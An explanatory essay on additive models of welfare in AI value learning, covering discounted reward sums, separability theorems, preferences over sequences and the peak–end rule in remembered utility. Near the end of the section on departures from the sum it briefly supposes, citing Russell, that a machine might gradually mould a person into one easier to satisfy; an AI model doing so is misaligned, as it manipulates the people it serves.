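# Preferences that do not add up over time: history, memory and hindsight in models of human welfare for AI systems

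## The additive model of welfare in value learning

Value learning is the project of building AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements, and then act on it. These systems need a mathematical account of wanting, which most designers borrow from economics and decision theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this practice. It describes the preference-based approach, often framed in terms of "reward" or "utility", as dominant in both the theory and practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The approach includes a narrower assumption that the goodness of a stretch of life is the sum of the goodness of its parts.

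### Preferences, histories and returns

Preferences rank options, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. A utility function assigns numbers to the ranking, say 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Any numbers in the same order would work equally well unless the choices involve risk. If she is indifferent between a certain coffee and a coin toss that yields tea or water, the number for coffee must be exactly halfway between the other two. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it had a utility function and chose whatever offers the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*).

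People rank histories as well as drinks. A history is the whole sequence of states, events and actions over a period, for example three days of walking in the hills, with rain on the first day, clear weather on the second and a long bus ride home on the third. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines human objectives over whole histories, as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) asks the reader to imagine living through two films of their own future, in compressed form, and then choosing between them. A person could rank whole lives in this way without assigning a number to each part.

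Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions pay, does cut the film into frames. A reward is the number that goes with one step of a history, and the return is the sum of those numbers. If the three days in the hills earn 2, 5 and 3, the return is 10. Designers usually add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

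With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 2 + 4.5 + 2.43 = 8.93. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a history has no end, but it builds in a strong preference for the near future. If γ is 0.9 per day, a pleasure thirty days away counts for about 4 per cent as much as the same pleasure now.

The reward is usually also Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The reward for the clear day is therefore 5 whether the day before was wet or dry.

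### Where the sums come in

Adding up pleasure is much older than computing. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, told legislators to judge the value of a pleasure or pain to a single person by its intensity, its duration, its certainty and its nearness in time. Nearly a century later, in 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth turned the first two into a calculation. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, took the smallest perceivable increment as the unit of both intensity and time. He also imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would trace the height of a person's pleasure on a moving sheet. The quantity of happiness between two dates is then the area under the curve:

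U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is moment utility, how good or bad the experience is at one instant, and U is total utility. Edgeworth acknowledged that the readings would be difficult to take. He wrote that time was "an affair of clockwork", but that atoms of pleasure were hard to tell apart.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived the project in *Back to Bentham?*, which gave axioms under which total utility is an integral over time. They meant this as a norm for how an observer should evaluate an episode once somebody has decided that experience is what counts, not as a description of how people judge their own past.

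They also distinguished two meanings of utility, a distinction that is important for value learning. Experienced utility is pleasure and pain. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he picks between the toasters at random. A learner that watched only his choices would conclude that he does not care which one he uses, which is right about his decision utility but misses the difference in experienced utility.

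Economists who study saving and spending usually work with discounted utility, the sum Σ βᵗu(xₜ), where xₜ is what a person consumes at time t and β has the same role as γ. Kahneman and colleagues argued against discounting experienced utility because nobody evaluates the total from any particular date. Edgeworth's area and the return in reinforcement learning are both sums, but they can rank the same two histories differently because pleasure that comes late enough adds almost nothing to a discounted sum.

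The sum over steps entered AI as part of what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches somebody act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. In the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell writes this unknown function as R(s, a, s′; θ), which gives a number for one state, one action and one next state, with θ standing for whatever the person cares about. With this notation, the value of a history is assumed to be a sum of values for single steps, whatever θ turns out to be, before the system has seen any behaviour.

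Assistance games, which Russell proposes as a replacement for the standard model, put a person and a robot in the same environment. The robot's only job is to maximise a reward function that the person knows and it does not. It starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and revises it as it watches the person. Russell compares this to the relationship between an employer and an employee in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, except that the robot has no interests of its own.

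His slides give a toy example. A person values paperclips at θ dollars each and staples at 1 − θ. Her θ is 0.49, but the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She moves first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.02 to her. But if the robot saw her do that, it would make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. She makes one of each instead, because the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. These totals are correct only if a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her whether it is the first or the fifty-first, and no matter what came before it.

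Many systems now learn from comparisons instead. A person looks at two histories, perhaps two clips of a robot moving or two conversations with a chatbot, and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of two statisticians of the 1950s. It makes the probability of preferring history A to history B the logistic function of the difference in their returns:

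P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

When two options have equal returns, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option whose return is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose return is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

The model allows for only one kind of human error, a slip that becomes exponentially rarer as the stakes grow. Russell shows in an endnote how a similar assumption can mislead. A robot is convinced that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents and that a paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar. A woman refuses to give up one staple for four paperclips. Only somebody who values a paperclip at less than 20 cents would refuse on reflection, but the robot has ruled that out, so it must treat her refusal as a mistake. If a paperclip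 is worth 25 cents, the mistake costs her 25 cents; if it is worth 30 cents, the mistake costs her 50. The smaller mistake is likelier, so as she keeps refusing, the robot becomes certain that a paperclip is worth 25 cents, which is false. More data could likewise make a learner certain of something false if all its hypotheses are sums and the person does not judge by sums.

The remaining sum runs over people. Edgeworth gave utility a third dimension, number, and ruled that anyone who feels one unit of pleasure for one unit of time is to "count for one". The greatest happiness was for him the largest possible total over all time and all sentient beings. Russell's slides take a more general form from the economist John Harsanyi, a weighted sum of individual utilities. Put that together with the sum over steps and a machine that serves many people maximises

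W = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is person i's reward at step t and wᵢ is that person's weight. The inner sum has to be a fair measure of each life before the outer one can mean much.

### Russell's challenge

The slides also list ways in which real people differ from the people in these models. Real people are computationally limited and emotional, and some are nasty. One entry reads "Inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences", with a reference to Kahneman's idea of two selves, one that lives through experiences and one that remembers them and makes the choices.

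In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that researchers first adopted sums of rewards for mathematical convenience and later justified them with technical assumptions under which adding is rational. Those assumptions, he writes, "need not hold in reality". His example is a choice between two sequences of pleasure, (10, 10, 10, 10, 10), which adds up to 50, and (0, 0, 40, 0, 0), which adds up to 40. A person may prefer the second, and no law of mathematics obliges her to go by the sum instead of, say, the maximum. Russell also doesn't think a machine should correct her. If a woman has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, he thinks it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret readings of her pleasure during the tasting favoured it.

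On its own, the choice of the second sequence refutes only the adding of raw pleasure readings. If those readings are used as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing the second sequence is about one in 22,000, so a woman who kept choosing it would appear to be repeatedly making a nearly impossible mistake. But a learner does not measure pleasure directly and can assign its own values. If it values the peak at more than five times a mild pleasure, and no pleasure at zero, the second sequence has the higher total and the choice fits an additive model. The theorem of Kahneman and colleagues also allows for this, because it adds up a transformed value of each moment's utility, which need not be the raw reading.

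Judging a history by its maximum is harder to fit into the additive model. A woman who judges this way prefers (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the first step must be worth more at 10 than at 0. But she is indifferent between (10, 0, 40, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 40, 0, 0), so the first step must also be worth the same at 10 as at 0. Her preference over histories is therefore non-additive in the strict sense that no sum of values assigned to separate periods can represent it, and measuring her pleasure more carefully will not change that.

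### Four departures from the sum

The walking trip shows at least four distinct problems behind the terms "non-additive" and "memory-laden", which Russell's slide lists together. These problems do not all challenge the additive model in the same way.

Suppose the walker, back at home, rates the trip by its best hour and its last, and pays little attention to how long the rain went on. Kahneman and colleagues report choices of this kind. Most of their participants, for example, preferred to repeat the longer of two painful immersions in cold water because it ended a little more mildly. The value of the walker's trip may still be the sum of its moments, even though her rating does not follow that sum. A system that learns from ratings has to treat hers either as a faulty report of the total or as evidence of what she cares about, and the two interpretations would lead it to act differently.

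Or suppose that she dreads the bus ride for a week beforehand and enjoys the photographs for ten years. Russell gives the example of a person carried through years of drudgery by one delightful memory, of a wedding day or an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam. Dread and reminiscence concern other times, but they are also experiences with dates of their own, so a sum can include them if it covers a long enough period. Kahneman and colleagues do this when they treat a Kenyan safari and the later slide shows and storytelling as one extended outcome. In practice, it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, found that the memory of a pain seemed to matter more to people when the painful event lay in the past than when it lay in the future, and that individuals differed widely.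 A standard allowance for memory would therefore probably fit few people.

The value of a moment can depend on its history or context. A hot bath is worth far more at the end of a wet day than after a day on the sofa. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the values of events do not add up, because whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. They therefore score experiences instead of events. The walk feels worse after tennis and gets a lower score, and the scores can still be added. This works for someone who can measure the experience itself. A reward function whose only input is "walk" or "book" will give the walk the same score on both days, and that score will be wrong on one of them.

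Finally, two years on, the walker has lost her taste for hills and wishes she had spent the money on cello lessons. She has changed the standard by which she judges. Russell distinguishes this preference change from a preference update, in which a person learns what she already liked, for example by tasting durian. A change reveals no such hidden fact. His extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery. Her welfare may add up over time under each standard, but the two standards will still give different totals for the trip. In Russell's real-life example, people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, and doctors have to decide which wishes to respect. A machine would face the same choice over a whole life. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks whether it should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time, and he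 adds that the machine might gradually mould the later person into one who is easier to satisfy.

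## Separability: what must hold for welfare to add up over time

If two histories have the same third day, that day adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot affect which total is larger. Separability over time is the matching property of preferences. A group of periods is separable if a person's ranking of histories that differ only in those periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose the walker would rather have sun on Friday and rain on Saturday than the reverse, given that she spends Sunday on a bus. If Friday and Saturday are separable from Sunday, she will have the same preference when she spends Sunday at a concert.

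Anyone who judges by a sum has separable preferences, because whatever two options share cancels when they are compared. The converse is less obvious, since a person may have separable preferences without adding anything up. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, published by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, gives the conditions under which separable preferences can be represented by a sum.

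### Debreu's theorem

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives the result in a slightly more general form. Suppose that at least three periods matter, in the sense that a change in any one of them can make some history better or worse. Suppose also that what happens in a period can vary without gaps, as a temperature can. Then a continuous sum

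V(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

represents a person's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions. She can compare any two histories. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They are continuous, so a strict preference survives a small enough change in either history. And every group of periods is separable from the rest.

The ranking then fixes the functions almost completely. One can add a constant to any of them, or multiply them all by the same positive number, but any other change would alter some preference. Continuity is harder to interpret than the other conditions. Wakker points out that no observation can confirm or refute it on its own, although it may have testable consequences when combined with the others.

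With only two periods, separability does not guarantee that welfare adds up over time. Suppose someone scores two days by counting the better day once and the worse day twice. She always wants more pleasure on either day, whatever the other is like, so each day is separable. She scores (0, 4) and (1, 2) equally, at 4, and (1, 8) and (3, 4) equally, at 10. If these ties came from a sum of separate values for the two days, adding the two equations and cancelling would make (0, 8) and (3, 2) equal as well, but she scores them 8 and 7. For two periods, Wakker adds a requirement, the Thomsen condition, that rules out such mismatches.

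A person who cares only about the best moment of a history meets every condition in the theorem except separability. When the third period is 0, she prefers (5, 0) to (4, 4) in the first two, because her best moment is 5 instead of 4. When the third period is 9, both histories have a best moment of 9, so she is indifferent.

### Koopmans and the discount factor

Debreu's theorem gives each period its own utility function, so a pleasure on Monday could count for ten times as much as the same pleasure on Tuesday. A discounted return needs one utility function for all periods and the same discount factor for each step of delay. Koopmans (1960) showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that a few simple postulates about how someone values an infinite programme of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes.

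Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the two main conditions. The first is separability for the first two periods alone, which means that trade-offs between today and tomorrow must not depend on what the person consumes later. The second is stationarity, which means that if two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, stationarity requires someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow to also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

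Stationarity extends the separability of the first two periods to the second and third, the third and fourth, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, every larger group turns out to be separable too, and the preferences fit a sum. Now delete a shared first period. The consumption that v₂ used to score moves under v₁, the consumption under v₃ moves under v₂, and the ranking stays the same. Since the ranking fixes the functions up to a common multiple, each must be the same multiple ρ of the one before it, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. The value of a programme is therefore

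u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

and ρ has to be less than 1, because otherwise a small improvement repeated for ever would have infinite value.

Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Koopmans never specified which programmes the person must rank, and that his axioms had the unforeseen effect of preventing utility from rising or falling without limit. They repair this by requiring, roughly, that the sufficiently remote future has little effect on any preference, and that every programme is exactly as good as some constant one.

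They also call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, because people violate it. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 31 days to one in 30. A sum over time can still represent both choices, for example if an apple counts for 1 today, 0.4 tomorrow, 0.1 in 30 days and 0.09 in 31. She violates Koopmans's condition but not Debreu's, and a learner could represent her preferences by replacing the constant discount factor with a separate weight for each delay.

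Neither theorem gives a reason to believe that people's preferences are separable. In a survey of models that relax the assumption, Becker and Boyd write that additive utility dominated economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, and that researchers set aside the question of whether it was plausible. Russell says much the same about sums of rewards.

### Non-linear and non-additive preferences

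Russell's chooser, who prefers a single moment at 40 to five at 10, may be adding up rescaled pleasures or judging by the maximum. If she squares each reading before adding, the single peak wins by 1,600 to 500. Her values are then non-linear, because 40 counts for sixteen times as much as 10, but they are still additive. Someone who judges by the maximum makes the same choice for a different reason. A sixth moment of 40, the same in both histories, tells the two people apart:

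| How she judges | Five moments at 10 against one at 40 | The same choice with a shared sixth moment at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the readings | 50 against 40 | 90 against 80 |
| Adds their squares | 500 against 1,600 | 2,100 against 3,200 |
| Takes the maximum | 10 against 40 | 40 against 40 |

The person who squares still prefers the peak by 1,100, but the person who takes the maximum no longer cares which history she gets. No rescaling of the readings can reproduce that change. So when three or more periods matter, an experimenter who wants to refute additivity itself must change something the two options share and see whether the preference between them changes.

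### The dinner experiment

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, ran this kind of test on 51 visitors to a science museum in Chicago. The visitors imagined planning their Saturday nights for five weekends. They first chose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant on the first weekend and the same dinner on the third, with every other Saturday at home, and 88 per cent chose the third. In the second choice, both plans also included an exquisite lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, and 51 per cent chose to have the French dinner on the first.

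Anyone with separable preferences would answer both questions the same way, apart from slips or ties. But the share choosing the later French dinner fell from 88 to 49 per cent, so at least 20 of the 51 people must have switched. Random slips of the usual kind do not explain the change. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a plan depends only on the difference in returns, and the lobster adds the same amount to both, so the model predicts the same split each time.

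Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, had found the same pattern among 37 undergraduates with only three weekends to plan. Without the lobster, 84 per cent put the French dinner on the second weekend instead of the first. With lobster on the third weekend, 57 per cent put it on the first. (The 1993 paper gives this last figure as 54 per cent, a difference of one student.)

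The two extra weekends in the museum version rule out the simple explanation that people like or dislike changes from one weekend to the next. The fourth Saturday is at home in all four plans, so a liking for the step up to lobster would add the same amount to both plans in the second choice. The interaction must therefore extend beyond neighbouring weekends.

Loewenstein and Prelec think people want good things to be spread over the whole interval as well as to improve. Their model starts from the total utility of a sequence and adds two corrections:

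value = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

Here dₜ is the utility that an even spread would have delivered by period t, minus what the sequence has delivered. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means she dislikes uneven spreading. In the three-weekend version, suppose a meal at home scores 0, French 1 and lobster 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2. Without lobster, the plan with French on the first weekend is worth 0.70 and the plan with French on the second is worth 0.87. With lobster, the same plans are worth 2.9 and 2.8, so the preference reverses.

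The dinners were imaginary, and the samples were small. The experiment also tests whether the values of dinners add up, not whether the values of experiences do. Loewenstein explains the reversal by anticipation. Looking forward to the lobster gives more pleasure in the second week than in the first, so a treat adds more value in the first week. In his formal model, a person's pleasure at each moment comes from eating and from looking forward, each further unit of pleasure adds less value, and the total value is a discounted integral over time. Preferences among dinners can therefore be non-additive even when the values of the underlying experiences add up.

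He also questions whether people have any reason to satisfy separability over time. The condition resembles a standard rule for choice under uncertainty. If two bets pay the same when it rains, that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them, because it never arrives if the weather is dry. Weekends differ from the outcomes of a bet because they all occur. The lobster dinner follows the French one, and if one affects the enjoyment of the other, a person has no reason to ignore that effect.

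### The argument for an integral of experience

Kahneman and colleagues accept that events can interact in this way, so they add up the utilities of moments rather than of events. Their integral follows from a few premises, which are open to different objections.

They assume that an observer can place every moment of experience on one scale with a fixed zero, which looks doubtful for something as private as pleasure. They reply by comparing pleasure with temperature. If someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water at different temperatures, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different stimuli can therefore produce the same neutral experience, which gives the scale a natural zero. They concede that the scale is unlikely to stay constant between radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult, which seriously limits any attempt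 to add up welfare over a whole life.

The first axiom is that adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility. Someone who judges an episode by its average pleasure will disagree, since a neutral hour lowers the average of a good afternoon. But she must also accept that adding mild pain improves a very painful episode. Most participants in the cold-water experiment chose the longer immersion, but Kahneman and colleagues report that people almost always reject the longer pain profile when they compare the two explicitly.

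The next axiom is that raising the utility of one moment, while the others stay the same, never lowers the total. A glorious first day may spoil the second by comparison, but this doesn't violate the axiom, because the second day's utility falls. Someone who thinks that a life is better for improving over time still has reason to reject the axiom, because a better beginning can make the improvement smaller.

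An hour at a given level also counts equally whenever it occurs. Many economists consider it rational to discount later utility, but Koopmans's result doesn't support them here, because his argument for impatience depends on an infinite future and these episodes have a maximum length. Kahneman and colleagues add that discounting favours self-destructive habits, which bring immediate benefits and later harm. They cite the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* for the view that duration deserves proper weight in personal prudence and social planning.

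Separability is the axiom that replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole. A walk that feels worse after a morning of tennis does not violate this axiom, because the moment utility recorded for the walk already includes the effect of the morning. *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* (Baucells and Bellezza, 2016) treats anticipation and memory similarly. Its model includes the pleasure of both in moment utility and still integrates moment utility over time.

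Someone who judges by the maximum can agree with every reading, care about nothing except experience, and still deny that a second moment at 9 adds anything to the first, so more accurate readings would not settle the disagreement. If the scale contains only pleasures, she also accepts the axioms about neutral stretches and higher readings, and rejects only separability. The argument gives her little reason to accept separability beyond the intuition that if one hour is better than another, it should be better whatever comes before and after it. Many people will find that convincing for pains, since a second hour of agony is plainly bad even after a first, but it is less obvious for pleasures.

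Given these premises, the proof is short. Divide the longest possible episode into three or more equal pieces. Separability yields a sum with one function for each piece, much as in Debreu's theorem. Because neutral stretches make no difference, a pleasure surrounded by neutral time is worth the same in the first piece as in the last, so all the functions are identical. Dividing the episode ever more finely then turns the sum into an integral,

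U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v converts each reading into its value and v(0) = 0.

Russell's chooser can accept everything up to this point because the function v can be curved. Kahneman and colleagues need a further axiom to reach Edgeworth's plain area under the curve, namely that raising both histories by the same amount for the same length of time must not change which is better. Russell's chooser violates this axiom because she adds squares. If the first moment of each of Russell's sequences goes up by 60, her total is 5,300 for the five mild pleasures and 5,200 for the peak, and her preference reverses. The axiom is reasonable only if equal differences in the readings stand for equal differences in value, and a scale can rank experiences correctly without having that property.

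## Remembered utility: how people judge past experiences

Calculating total utility requires a measurement for every moment of an experience, and people do not keep such records of their own lives. When a friend asks the walker how her three days in the hills went, she answers from memory. Her answer is the trip's remembered utility, which is how good or bad she now judges the whole trip to have been. This judgement could match the trip's total utility, and so could the trip's decision utility, which is the weight she gives it when choosing whether to go again. But people deciding whether to repeat an experience often have little to go on except their memory of it, so remembered utility shapes decision utility whether or not it matches the total. Kahneman and colleagues maintain that retrospective judgements contain systematic errors, which can make people prefer an option that is plainly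 worse.

Russell's slides refer to Kahneman's two selves, the experiencing self and the remembering self. These are only names for two ways one person evaluates the same hours, but the distinction matters because the two evaluations often differ.

### The peak–end rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compare two forms that a memory might take. It might be like a film, which replays each scene for as long as it lasted, or like a few snapshots, which do not directly record time. With snapshots, a person's judgement of the whole experience would be a weighted average of how they felt at each of those moments.

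The peak–end rule is a version with two snapshots, the most intense moment and the last:

R = (u_peak + u_end) / 2

Here R is remembered utility, and the other two terms are moment utilities. The formula does not include the episode's duration. Duration neglect is the broader finding that duration has little or no independent effect on later evaluations. The word "independent" matters because a long ordeal may also hurt more by the end, and people would then judge it more harshly even if they gave no weight to its length.

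Some of the first evidence came from asking people to judge somebody else's discomfort. Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise experiments from 1992 in which Varey and Kahneman described a person who rated their discomfort from 0 to 10 every five minutes, for example while listening to a loud drill. One series of ratings was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The second has five extra minutes of discomfort, but people reliably judged it less bad. The ratings add up to 15 and 19, whereas the peak–end rule gives 8 and 6. Across all the episodes, the rule accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in people's judgements, and duration for only another 3 per cent.

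### Film clips and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested how people judge their own experiences. They showed 32 students film clips with no plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier or surgeons performing an amputation. Each student saw some clips in a short version and others in a version about three times as long. The students moved a sliding knob to report how they felt from second to second. After each clip, they marked a 100-millimetre line to rate how much pleasure or displeasure the whole clip had given them.

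The longer pleasant clips scored 53 on average and the shorter ones 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clip of waves breaking on a beach scored lower in its long version, 45 against 51, even though the viewers' average feelings stayed positive throughout. Only 16 students saw each version, so this comparison is weak evidence. The students rated the longer unpleasant clips worse, at 65 against 55. But they also felt worse as those clips went on, and once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for the peak and final readings, the correlation between length and judgement fell to almost zero. They advise caution about that calculation, partly because a longer clip has more chances to produce an extreme reading. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

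Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues describe the cold-water experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In the short trial, people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most found the warmer water still painful, but distinctly less so. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

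Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 at 14 °C and falls steadily to 6 as the water warms. If one point of pain for one minute counts as one unit, the short trial totals 8 units and the long trial 11.5. The peak–end rule gives them scores of 8 and 7, so it predicts that people will choose the long trial, as most did. Unlike the dinners in Loewenstein and Prelec's experiment, the pain was real, and the participants had felt both trials before they chose.

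### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and later judged how much pain they had felt in total. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes, but they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

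Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier analysis of 101 colonoscopy patients whose procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Duration did not significantly predict the patients' evaluations, either immediately afterwards or a month later. It also did not predict the evaluations by the doctor and nurse who were present.

These correlations do not prove that a mild ending causes a better memory, because procedures that end mildly may differ in other ways. To test whether it does, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened each patient's assignment envelope only after the doctor had finished inserting the instrument, so the assignment could not affect the earlier stages. The patients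 never learned which group they were in.

| | Standard procedure | Prolonged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Only the differences in final pain and remembered discomfort were statistically significant. The trial shows that a gentler ending modestly improves patients' memory of a real medical procedure. It does not show that patients who suffered more remembered less suffering. The prolonged procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the prolonged group and 99 for the standard one. This rough calculation suggests that any pain the pause added was too small to distinguish from chance differences between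 the groups.

The results on whether patients came back are less clear than people often suggest. Over a median of 5.3 years, the return rates differed by five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The standard group included more people who had already had a colonoscopy, 47 per cent against 41, and such patients are much more likely to have another. After adjusting for this and two other predictors, Redelmeier and colleagues found that the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the prolonged group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent. Among patients with at most one of the three predictors, 43 per cent returned after the prolonged procedure and 32 per cent after the standard one. Among the others, the rates were almost identical. Because the researchers identified the three predictors from the same data, the result would be more convincing if a second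 trial replicated it.

### Averages, holidays and ordinary days

The trial also produced a result that fits poorly with the peak–end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). Its correlation with duration was 0.10. Peak and final pain combined could predict remembered discomfort better than either alone, but average pain is clearly a serious alternative predictor.

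Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, reached a similar conclusion from 174 effect sizes. Peak–end scores correlated with later evaluations at 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This effect is large, but only comparable to the effect of the average over the whole experience. Duration had essentially no effect.

The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that people rely on the peak and the end in particular. Averaging all the moments is enough to produce the reversals. The ratings 2, 5 and 8 average 5, and adding a final 4 lowers the average to 4.75. In the cold-water example, the average falls from 8 to about 7.7. Someone who averages every moment will therefore also choose the longer trial, even if they remember perfectly how each moment felt.

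The peak–end rule fits longer and more varied episodes less well. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux found that it approximately predicted how happy people remembered being on holiday, but happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours was a better predictor. The length of the holiday made a negligible difference. Miron-Shatz found that people's evaluations of whole days did not appear to follow the rule. The rule is hard to apply to a day or a holiday because neither has an obvious final moment. The end of the walker's trip could be the last hour on the bus, the last day or her arrival at home, and a flexible enough definition of the end could make the rule fit almost any result.

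Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, studied remembered well-being in everyday life, using four samples that included 1,889 people and 131,575 reports of how they felt at the time. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced later judgements of well-being. But the size of the effect depended on whether the researchers defined peaks and ends as single moments, days or weeks, and on whether the question about the past was global or more specific. If the wording of a question changes how much an ending affects the answer, the answer cannot simply measure how much the person values endings.

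Morewedge and colleagues (2009) found that people were sensitive to duration when they judged things they knew well, such as a ringing telephone or their regular commute. Few people know how long a colonoscopy normally takes, so they may have no idea whether 40 minutes is long.

Some designers already rely on the peak–end rule. People who label their own emotions for a computer model usually review a whole recording, for example of a game they have just played. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) predicts where a player's feelings changed most, asks for labels only around those points and fills in the rest by interpolation. In a test with 25 participants, this reduced the workload without lowering the quality of the labels. The rule only weakly supports the method, because it describes which moments influence a person's verdict on an episode. The moments in between may still matter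 to her welfare, and the rule gives no reason to think that anyone can reconstruct them from the peaks.

### Is it a mistake to choose more pain?

The argument that choosing the longer cold-water trial is a mistake has two premises: the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more, and more pain is worse than less. The longer trial is therefore worse, and people who choose it are choosing badly by their own standards, since they presumably don't enjoy cold water.

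The experimenters built the first premise into the design, but it assumes that the comparison can ignore any pain after the hand leaves the water. A hand may keep aching after a minute at 14 °C, so the half-minute after the short trial may not be painless. But for the short trial to involve more total pain, the hand would probably have to hurt more in the air than in the slightly warmer water, which is hard to believe.

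Bad memories can also be painful, which Redelmeier and colleagues give as one reason for trying to improve them. A short procedure that ends at its worst moment could cause more pain in the long run than a longer one if the memory troubles the patient for years. That would be a reason to count those years in the sum, though it applies better to a frightening operation than to a minute in cold water.

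The second premise, which Fredrickson and Kahneman call temporal monotonicity, is that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse and adding moments of pleasure should make it better. They defend a stronger principle, that suffering adds up, with the example of daily injections. Anyone who agrees that the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted an additive measure of suffering. The example is persuasive about the amount of suffering, but the value of an episode may also depend on other things, particularly how it ends.

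Fredrickson found some support for this in a study of conversations between new acquaintances. After three half-hour sessions, participants gave their impression of the whole relationship. This impression closely matched how they had felt in the last conversation if they believed the relationship ended that day, but not if they expected to continue on another day. The last conversation was equally recent for both groups, so recency does not explain the difference. It seems to have counted for more when it was a farewell. In a later review, *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* (2000), Fredrickson calls the evidence for the rule robust but qualified, and draws attention to the personal meanings that people associate with particular moments.

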